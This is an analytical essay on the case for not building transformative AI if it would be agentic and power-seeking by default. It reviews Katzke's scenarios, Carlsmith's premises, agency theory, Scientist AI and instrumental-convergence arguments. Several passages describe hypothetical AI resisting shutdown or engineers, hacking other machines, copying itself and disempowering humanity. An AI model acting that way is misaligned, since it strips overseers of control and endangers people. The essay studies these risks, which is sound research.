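# The case for not building transformative AI if it would be agentic and power-seeking by default

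## The argument and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some researchers expect that such AI would make and carry out plans that take power away from people, unless someone managed to prevent this. If they are right, one response is not to build it. Corin Katzke, a researcher at the AI policy group Convergence Analysis, proposed this as one of four strategies, each for a different way that advanced AI might turn out.

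Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The paper also gives a concrete test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. It could develop another technology that brings about transformative change, doing everything human scientists do without their help. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. Or it could drive transformative change directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

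The bar for "transformative" AI is higher than the word suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because they have heard talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. Mass surveillance as it stood in 2019 would also fall short of the bar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) grants that it might permanently help authoritarian governments suppress dissent, but places its effect far below that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

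### Two questions and four scenarios

Katzke asks whether transformative AI would be agentic by default, and then whether agentic AI would be power-seeking by default. In this debate, an agent is a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping control over resources, options or people in ways the designers did not intend.

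Plenty of bad behaviour is not power-seeking by that definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the AI is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to take back control of the grid.

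Katzke combines the two questions using scenario planning. Convergence Analysis recommends this method for AI because forecasting has worked poorly there. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. A scenario planner picks a few features that determine which policies make sense, gives each a small number of values, and asks how a strategy would fare under every combination. Two features with two values each make four scenarios. Scenario planning does not estimate which scenario is real, so Katzke can recommend against building transformative AI in one of them without predicting that we live in it.

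| | Power-seeking by default | Not power-seeking by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Agentic by default** | Scenario 1: don't build transformative AI | Scenario 3: AIs as collaborators |
| **Not agentic by default** | Scenario 2: don't build agents, and develop defences against them | Scenario 4: AIs as tools |

In Scenario 1, agency is important or even necessary for superhuman performance at some tasks, and the resulting agents are likely to seek power. Existential catastrophe is then the default outcome of developing transformative AI, and Katzke concludes in a single sentence that the strategy should be to avoid building it.

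In Scenario 2, by contrast, transformative AI arrives as a collection of specialised services, such as translation, and nobody has any extra incentive to build agents. A single superintelligent agent could still threaten catastrophe, so one reckless developer could undo everyone else's restraint, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Katzke recommends using the services to develop defences against such agents as quickly as possible. A mistake about whether agency is the default would therefore almost reverse the advice, from not building transformative AI to quickly putting it to use.

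In Scenario 3, AI is agentic but does not seek power. Other dangers then take priority, and people might have to treat AI systems as peers if agency turns out to bring moral standing. In Scenario 4, AI systems are tools, and the main danger is how people use them. Neither scenario is necessarily safe. Convergence Analysis lists four routes from AI to catastrophe: deliberate misuse, competition that pushes everyone towards danger, accidents in complex systems, and agents whose goals differ from those of their operators. Katzke's table sorts scenarios only by the last of these.

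Katzke calls this part of his work speculative and offers it to prompt further research. He also acknowledges that agency and power-seeking come in degrees, which a four-box table cannot show.

### From Carlsmith's six premises to two

The two questions are what remains of a longer argument. Carlsmith's report has six premises, each of which supposes that the earlier ones are true. The short labels below come from a critique of the argument by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By 2070, on Carlsmith's argument:

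1. Possibility: people will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems with three properties. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan as agents. And they have "strategic awareness", a model of the world good enough to show them what they would gain from power over humans.
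2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some of the deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and with a large impact, say over $1 trillion of damage between them.
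5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Katzke groups premises 1 and 2 as the claim that transformative AI will be agentic and strategically aware, and premises 3 to 6 as the claim that such systems will end up disempowering humanity. He then assumes that the system performs all important tasks at a superhuman level, where Carlsmith requires only some, and admits that this assumption is "not an innocuous" one. A system that beats the best humans at military, business and political strategy must understand power, so strategic awareness no longer needs a separate premise. Katzke also assumes that if such a system seeks power, it will succeed and the result will be catastrophic. He leaves the question of when anyone could build it to other work.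 The remaining claims are that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic transformative AI will seek power.

Katzke's shorter version of the argument is easier to handle, but it leaves the difficulty of alignment implicit in the words "by default", whereas Carlsmith's has a separate premise for it. Alignment means making an AI system's objectives and behaviour match what its designers intend. Someone who thinks this is difficult but achievable could accept both of Katzke's claims, taking them to describe what happens when alignment fails, and still expect things to go well. Carlsmith also tried a shorter version, with three premises, and kept alignment difficulty as one of them. He warns that when an argument has very few premises, it can be hard to see how many separate things have to be true for its conclusion to hold.

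Carlsmith and Katzke also make different kinds of claim. Carlsmith forecasts what will happen by a certain date, taking everyone's precautions into account, and sets aside the question of what to do about it. Katzke describes what would happen without special precautions and argues for a policy on that basis.

### From "transformative" to "superintelligent"

Katzke's assumption shifts the argument from transformative AI to superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system that is superhuman at all important tasks is superintelligent, or close to it. But the strategy in Scenario 1 is to avoid building transformative AI, which is a wider class. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* explains that "superintelligent" describes what a system can do, while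 "transformative" describes its effect on the world.

AI could be transformative without being able to overpower humanity. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be the less restrictive term, and imagined AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Such AI might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, which would make it transformative, while outperforming people in only a few domains. Katzke assumes that transformative AI could overpower humanity, but it is far from obvious that this kind could.

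Carlsmith's argument does not require AI systems to be superintelligent or transformative. He remarks in a footnote that transformation is "the result, not the cause". AI that disempowered all of humanity would have transformed the world, but AI might also transform the world without being able to disempower humanity.

Other versions of the argument are about superintelligence from the start. Katzke switched to the term "artificial superintelligence" in a later paper on the race between states, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt development, also uses the term. A defender of Scenario 1 can narrow the argument to superintelligence, giving up the claim about transformative AI in general, or can try to show that less capable transformative systems are also dangerous. Narrowing the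 argument makes it easier to defend, but the ban it supports would cover fewer systems.

### The argument in numbered steps

Katzke did not write the case for Scenario 1 out as a formal argument. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Transformative AI would, by default, be an agent.
2. Agentic transformative AI would, by default, seek power over people.
3. Unchecked power-seeking by such a system is an existential catastrophe.
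4. We should avoid doing what leads by default to an existential catastrophe.
5. So we should not build transformative AI.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about what would happen, and together they are meant to show that building transformative AI leads by default to existential catastrophe. Step 4 is a claim about what people ought to do, and no policy follows from the other three steps without it.

Existential catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using a broader definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is why he needs his sixth premise. On Ord's definition, a world run by AI might not be a catastrophe if the systems in charge made good use of it. Thorstad mentions the view that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. On the narrower definition,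 a permanent loss of control is a catastrophe whatever the systems do next. This makes step 3 much easier to accept, but someone who thinks AI rule might turn out well will now object to step 4 instead. Carlsmith is concerned with a loss of power that AI systems force on people, and he allows that humanity might one day rightly choose to share power with them.

Step 3 also depends on the word "unchecked", which Katzke can largely take for granted because he assumes a superintelligent system. Carlsmith does not assume one. He thinks it plausible that people would catch and contain some early attempts at seizing power, and he treats the escalation from damaging incidents to total disempowerment as a separate claim to prove.

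Steps 1 and 2 can also both be true without power-seeking agents being the default result of building transformative AI. Suppose "by default" means "more likely than not", and there is a 70 per cent chance that transformative AI is agentic and a 70 per cent chance that it seeks power if it is agentic. Both steps are then true, but the chance of getting an agent that seeks power is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. That is still a worrying risk, but a defender has to either claim more than a bare majority at each step or rest the case on the size of the risk instead of on a default outcome.

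### Three meanings of "by default"

Besides "more likely than not", "by default" often means the most likely result if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, as milk goes sour by default if nobody refrigerates it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) uses this sense when it warns that superintelligent agents would by default have incentives to acquire resources that humanity is using, and that designers must take care to avoid building such systems. MIRI now calls human extinction the "default outcome" if governments do not step in, and its research leaders put the chance above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. The 2014 warning describes what happens if designers don't take care, while the later forecast describes what happens if governments don't act, and so already allows for whatever safety work companies do unprompted. People who agree that catastrophe is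 the default can therefore disagree about how much it would take to avert it.

A default can also be whatever incentives favor. In Carlsmith's example, people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. This creates an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for tables that do not burn. Similarly, companies might build agents because agents are the cheapest way to do work that customers will pay for, whether or not anyone wants an agent as such.

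The remaining sense concerns goals, and it rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as power, serve a wide range of final goals. Money, for example, helps with most things a person might want, so one can expect people in general to have a use for it without knowing their particular goals. Carlsmith observes that few people would find it worthwhile to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, while most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Thorstad uses money to make the opposite point. It would further many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The claim that power would help an agent is therefore different from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and the claim that it will do so to the point of permanently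 disempowering humanity is much stronger than either.

The conclusion follows only if "by default" means the same thing throughout, and step 4 requires it to mean what happens without special effort. Supporters usually defend the earlier steps using the other two senses. They argue for step 1 from incentives. Carlsmith's strongest reason for expecting agents, for example, is that they would be useful. They argue for step 2 from what would help with most possible goals. Each step then needs a further argument to show what would actually happen if nobody intervened. That argument is fairly easy to make for step 1, since companies tend to build what is profitable unless something stops them. It is harder to make for step 2, because customers have no use for a system that resists its owner, and developers will try to train such behaviour out as part of ordinary business.

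The incentive argument for step 1 also implies that the strategy would be hard to carry out. If agents are the default because so many people stand to gain from building them, a decision not to build transformative AI has to withstand pressure from those same people.

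## Would transformative AI be agentic by default?

A definition of "agent" can be broad enough to include a thermostat or narrow enough to exclude most software. The claim that transformative AI would be agentic is trivially true if the definition includes thermostats, so anyone who relies on the claim has to specify how much agency they mean.

### What makes something an agent

Philosophers worked out their definitions of agency for human beings. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people act when a belief and a desire together give them a reason to act and cause them to do so. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this account leaves out intention, which is different from wanting. A dieter can want cake all afternoon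 and sensibly never buy any, but if he intends to buy a cake and neither buys one nor changes his mind, something has gone wrong. An intention stays in force until there is a reason to reconsider it, and it leads to further intentions, such as finding a bakery that is open. Bratman saw plans as large intentions of this kind.

An AI agent is usually defined as a system with a model of the world, objectives and plans, which correspond to belief, desire and intention. A system that never settles on a course of action is therefore not an agent, even if it knows a great deal and can rank possible outcomes from better to worse.

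Definitions like these are too broad. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. A suitable belief and desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on how to exclude such cases. This hardly matters for judging the danger from AI, because wrongly counting a few systems as agents is safer than missing one.

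Daniel Dennett defines an agent by its behaviour, regardless of what is inside it. His test in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is to assume that a thing is a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, work out what such an agent would do, and see whether the prediction comes true. If this works reliably for a wide range of behaviour, the thing is an agent. A lectern fails because crediting it with a desire to stay where it is only predicts what everyone already knew. If Dennett is right, nobody can be sure that an AI system is not an agent before watching what it does.

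Christian List and Philip Pettit extended the idea to organisations in *Group Agency* (2011). A company can have a view of how things are, goals, and the ability to act on both, and its views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is strong and costs are low. Ann believes both conditions hold, Ben believes only that demand is strong, and Cara believes only that costs are low. A majority accepts each condition, but only Ann wants to build. If the board votes on each condition separately and acts on the results, the company builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose.

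### How much agency the argument needs

The definitions give different results for different systems:

| System | Model of the world | Objective | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature | One setting | None |
| Chess program | A board and its rules | To win the game | Many moves ahead, within the game |
| Translation system | Potentially very broad | A good translation of the text it receives | None beyond the text |
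| Company | Markets, laws, rivals, staff | Profit, growth | Years ahead, wherever it pays |

One can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but its wiring diagram works just as well, and better when a wire comes loose. The only practical way to predict a strong chess program's moves is to suppose that it is trying to win, so it passes Dennett's test. It is still no threat to anyone, because its model of the world contains only chess pieces. It can't plan to distract its opponent, even though that might win it more games. By contrast, an excellent translation system might know a great deal about people and politics, but its task is only to turn one text into another.

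Only the company has all the features that the argument depends on. Its model of the world includes people and what they can do to help or stop it. Its objectives concern the world at large, beyond any single task. It carries out long plans without asking an outsider to approve each step. An AI system could have these features without being conscious or having a single clear goal, although a "messy" agent with many competing drives may be less likely to seek power than a "clean" one.

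In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) tried to place several real systems on such a scale, rating them by a cluster of traits that included agent-like behaviour, planning and strategic awareness. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, scored "none/low", and so did Tesla's self-driving software. ChatGPT scored low to medium, and CICERO, which negotiates with other players in the board game Diplomacy, scored medium. The only high rating went to Gato, a Google DeepMind model that could play video games, chat and control a robot arm. Gato was not especially good at any of these, which shows that a system can be agentic without being very capable. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and ChatGPT's dates from when it mostly answered questions.

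### Why agents might win

Before he wrote about transformative AI, Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, while an agent would also drive the car. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he thought people should expect advanced AI to work like Google Maps.

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Its economic argument is that people mostly want things done, and that requiring a person to approve every action slows the work down. If human approval takes up half the time for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. More generally, if people account for a share *h* of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*h*.

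Human supervisors can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Branwen writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of disaster may slow or stop the spread of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to use them.

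Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so once it has learned when acting is useless, it should do at least as well as a tool, and better where acting helps. For example, a clinical trial that is adjusted as results come in can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs.

This second argument relies on a very broad sense of "agent". Branwen counts a neural network as acting when it chooses which part of an image to focus on or which examples to learn from. Such choices can make a system much better at its job without giving it any objective in the outside world. Language models are a partial counterexample, because they got most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text, and developers trained them to act as agents afterwards.

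That later training gives another reason to expect agents. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score. A system that gives up at the first obstacle will score worse than one that finds a way around it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, concludes that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) agrees that reinforcement learning arguably makes language models more consistently goal-directed, but adds that the resulting system may not adopt the score as its goal. This caveat bears more on what a system would pursue than on whether it would pursue anything. A system that has learned to overcome obstacles in pursuit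 of some goal is an agent even if nobody can tell what the goal is.

A tool might also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. The AI system is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. Someone would still have to follow that advice. The argument therefore gives another reason people might be tempted to turn a tool into an agent, but does not show that a tool would become one unaided.

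### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) instead expects superintelligence to arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or designing a component. Some of these services develop new services, so the collection can improve very quickly even though no system in it rewrites itself. Drexler argues that once there is a service for everything people want done, a single agent that can do everything offers no compelling extra value. Developers could still build agents, but as one product among many.

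Drexler also disputes the idea that more powerful optimisation makes AI more dangerous. A car optimised for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, developers who optimise a system to do a limited task cheaply will tend to remove abilities the task does not require, including the ability to make elaborate plans about other things.

AI has not developed in quite this way. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but today's leading language models can translate, write software and plan a journey. Training one general model for thousands of tasks turned out to be practical. But Drexler's argument depends more on limited goals than on narrow knowledge. He expected good translation to require broad knowledge of the world, and he pointed out that a system can have such knowledge and still do only the task it is given.

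Matteucci and colleagues think people would give up surprisingly little if they used only systems with low agency. They expect such systems to speed up work on new drugs and materials, disease diagnosis, energy and food production. The losses would come in areas that reward autonomy and long-range planning, such as long-term strategy, military operations in hostile environments and autonomous scientific discovery. The loss of autonomous discovery matters here because one of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI is that it does everything human scientists do, without their help. Low-agency AI would fail that test, though it might still transform the world by making human scientists much faster.

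### Could many services add up to one agent?

The whole collection of services might be an agent even if no single service is, but Drexler finds it strange to assume that this would happen naturally. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several systems into one. Some services will compete, or exist to criticise the others' proposals. A customer can also consult one service about another, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

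List and Pettit's work on groups suggests that this conclusion is premature. They agree that combining many people's preferences is hopelessly difficult, but they see this as a reason to treat some groups as agents, because a group that cannot simply add up its members' views has to form its own, as the board in the factory example did. Rivalry does not prevent this either, since a company still carries out plans while its departments fight over budgets. Drexler concedes that people could combine services to produce any behaviour a single agent is capable of, and he regards the unintended emergence of troublesome agents as a real concern.

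Whether a set of AI services forms an agent depends on how people connect them. A translation service and a route planner that merely share a customer do not form an agent. Services can form one if one component holds an overall objective, tracks progress and assigns tasks to the others. One sign of such an agent would be that when a service fails, the rest find another way to the same result. Such a system is not difficult to build. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* describes "LM agents", which consist of a language model inside a larger program that gives it tools such as internet search.

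### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that is highly intelligent but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities instead of acting. It could suggest hypotheses, help design experiments, and check the actions that AI agents propose. LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded to develop it, divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness, and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can affect the world. Each comes in degrees, and LawZero wants to maximise intelligence while minimising the other two.

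*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. First, software would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the engineer said that the bridge is safe", and the system has to work out how likely the bridge is to be safe. This is meant to stop it from picking up human drives by imitating human writing. Second, the system learns to match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the data. The training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, so it gets no practice in steering events.

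Third, a guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of some specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of the two estimates. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by more than a set amount, the system withholds it. For example, an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would raise the log-odds by about 2.3.

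The 2026 paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of harm too much even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training. *C* is the most that training could multiply the dangerous fraction by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

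Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the predictor could cause a serious catastrophe only by underestimating the danger many times in a coordinated way. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in the training favours such a pattern. But they have not measured either number in a working system. The software that separates facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements. The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor.

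Scientist AI is therefore a serious design that nobody has yet shown to be competitive. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Supporters of Scientist AI don't assume that it would replace agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch and a Scientist AI predicts the consequences.

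### What developers have built by 2026

Leading AI companies were already working on general-purpose agents when Bengio and colleagues made their proposal in 2025. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of progress. It records or estimates how long a human expert would take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

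Progress has since become faster. In January, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra's best guess for the end of the year was 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR published new measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

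The exact figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take. The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains are all above 30 minutes, so this finding is no reason to discount them.

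Time horizons measure what agents can do in tests, not how widely people use them at work. Even in tests, agents remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI acknowledges the same gap in its own data, according to Faisal. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. The same is true of business and political strategy, which are among the skills that would matter most to an AI system seeking power.

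Today's agents thus have some of the properties the argument relies on. They know a great deal about people and can carry out long plans without supervision. It is less clear that they have objectives beyond the task. A week-long programming job is still a bounded task, and Drexler could call it a service.

### Is agency needed, or is it just what gets built?

Someone who predicts that transformative AI will be agentic may mean that companies will choose to build agents, or that nothing else would work. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Companies are building agents, customers are paying for them, and the agents' abilities are growing quickly.

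The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Branwen's argument about intelligence supports it only if choosing what to compute counts as agency. The success of reinforcement learning is better evidence, because the training that has produced the largest recent gains in coding and mathematics also trains models to pursue goals. But those gains could simply reflect where developers have put their effort. Scientist AI would be a strong counterexample if it matched the best agents at scientific reasoning, but this has not yet been tested.

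Running a military campaign or a company means making plans and carrying them out, so any system that does either is an agent. A tool could advise a general, but that is a different task from running the campaign. Katzke's assumption that the AI performs all important tasks at a superhuman level therefore comes close to assuming that it is an agent.

If transformative AI would be agentic only because companies prefer to build agents, governments could in principle forbid agents and still allow transformative tools. But a tool that could advise a general brilliantly could be turned into an agent with little more than a program that carried out its advice. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

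## Would agentic AI seek power by default? The theoretical arguments

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI agents, even a chess-playing robot, would resist harm to themselves and try to acquire resources, whatever their goals. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it would have a reason to acquire money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro predicted that such a robot would also break into other machines and copy itself, unless its designers were very careful. Some members of his lecture audiences have stood up and screamed at him, although his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily, according to *The Basic AI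 Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea. He starts from the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is truly good and come to want it. Bostrom replies that he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that an agent could have all of these skills while lacking whatever else moral insight requires.

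Bostrom names five means that agents with very different final goals would converge on: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants digits of pi will get more of them if it survives, still wants them tomorrow, and has more computers. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom dislikes because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file a tax return, for example, even though most people file one because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want to do.

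An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check the count again and again. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking uses up something it cares about. Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. An agent may not bother to acquire resources if they are hard to get, and the presence of equally powerful rivals complicates matters in ways he says nobody fully understands. Intelligence isn't always worth having either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

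### Usefulness and pursuit

Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the two claims in *Instrumental Divergence*. He points out that whether an agent should pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what the agent would have to give up to get it, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and what the alternatives are. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim about pursuit, because only that claim is a prediction about what an AI system would do.

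The claim that power is useful is also true by definition if "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up. Gallow points out that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if you can get them without giving anything up, yet nobody expects superintelligent robots to collect them. The philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts can support the frightening conclusions.

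A natural objection to Gallow is that a superintelligence could acquire resources much more easily than a human could. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This goes a little too far, because time, energy and the risk of failure are drawbacks for any agent whose goal they set back, and a more capable agent usually needs less time and energy and fails less often. But even smaller drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefits, which depend on the goal.

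For some goals, Bostrom's five means are useless or worse. Gallow gives three examples, each about an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia:

- Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would just keep you waiting.
- Sia's only goal is to end her own existence, and she has the chance to do it now. She has no reason to preserve herself.
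- Sia wants to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press only the right-hand one, which in turn makes her want to press only the left. Changing her goals is the best way to achieve them.

These cases show that not every possible agent would seek power. They do little to weaken Bostrom's claim, which is only that a wide range of agents would. Going further requires asking how many goals favour seeking power, or how likely an agent is to have one of them.

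### Counting goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues made the best-known attempt to answer this mathematically. Thorstad describes their model in detail, and a small example shows how it works.

Suppose that an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or carry on and choose one of three end states, A, B or C, where it will then stay. It cares only about where it ends up, so its goal can be represented by ranking the four possible outcomes from best to worst, without ties. Of the 24 possible rankings, 6 put shutdown first and lead the agent to accept it, while the other 18 lead it to carry on. If every ranking is equally likely, three quarters of such agents will avoid shutdown, though none of them cares about survival for its own sake. With 99 end states instead of three, the proportion would be 99 per cent.

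Turner and colleagues generalise this to agents that move through many states over time. They compare whole futures instead of end states, and describe each future by how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose that every future available after choice X matches one available after choice Y once some states have swapped labels. Then, however one assigns values to the states, at least as many rearrangements of those values make Y the best choice as make X the best. The full theorem also requires that the agent cannot reach the futures that follow X or Y by any other route. Shutdown usually leads to only one future, so it tends not to be the best choice.

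They also define the power an agent has in a state *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts perfectly. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E is an average over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns that total into an average reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the example has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The state from which the agent can choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

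The result rests on strong assumptions. The agent has a single goal, which assigns a reward to each state, and it always finds the best plan for achieving that goal. Its designers have no influence on the goal, so shutdown is as likely as any other state to have the highest reward. The proportions also depend on how one divides the future into states. If A, B and C differ only in ways that no agent would care about, they are really one state, and the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown falls from three quarters to a half.

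The theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care about the distant future will accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

### Three weak biases

Gallow also supposes that Sia's desires are random, and works out which choices she is likely to make. In a single decision between two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, however the options are described. But he finds three ways her choices would be biased.

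She would lean towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes mixes good ones with bad ones, so it is seldom the best or the worst available. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, which has three options, she has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable and about a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least predictable.

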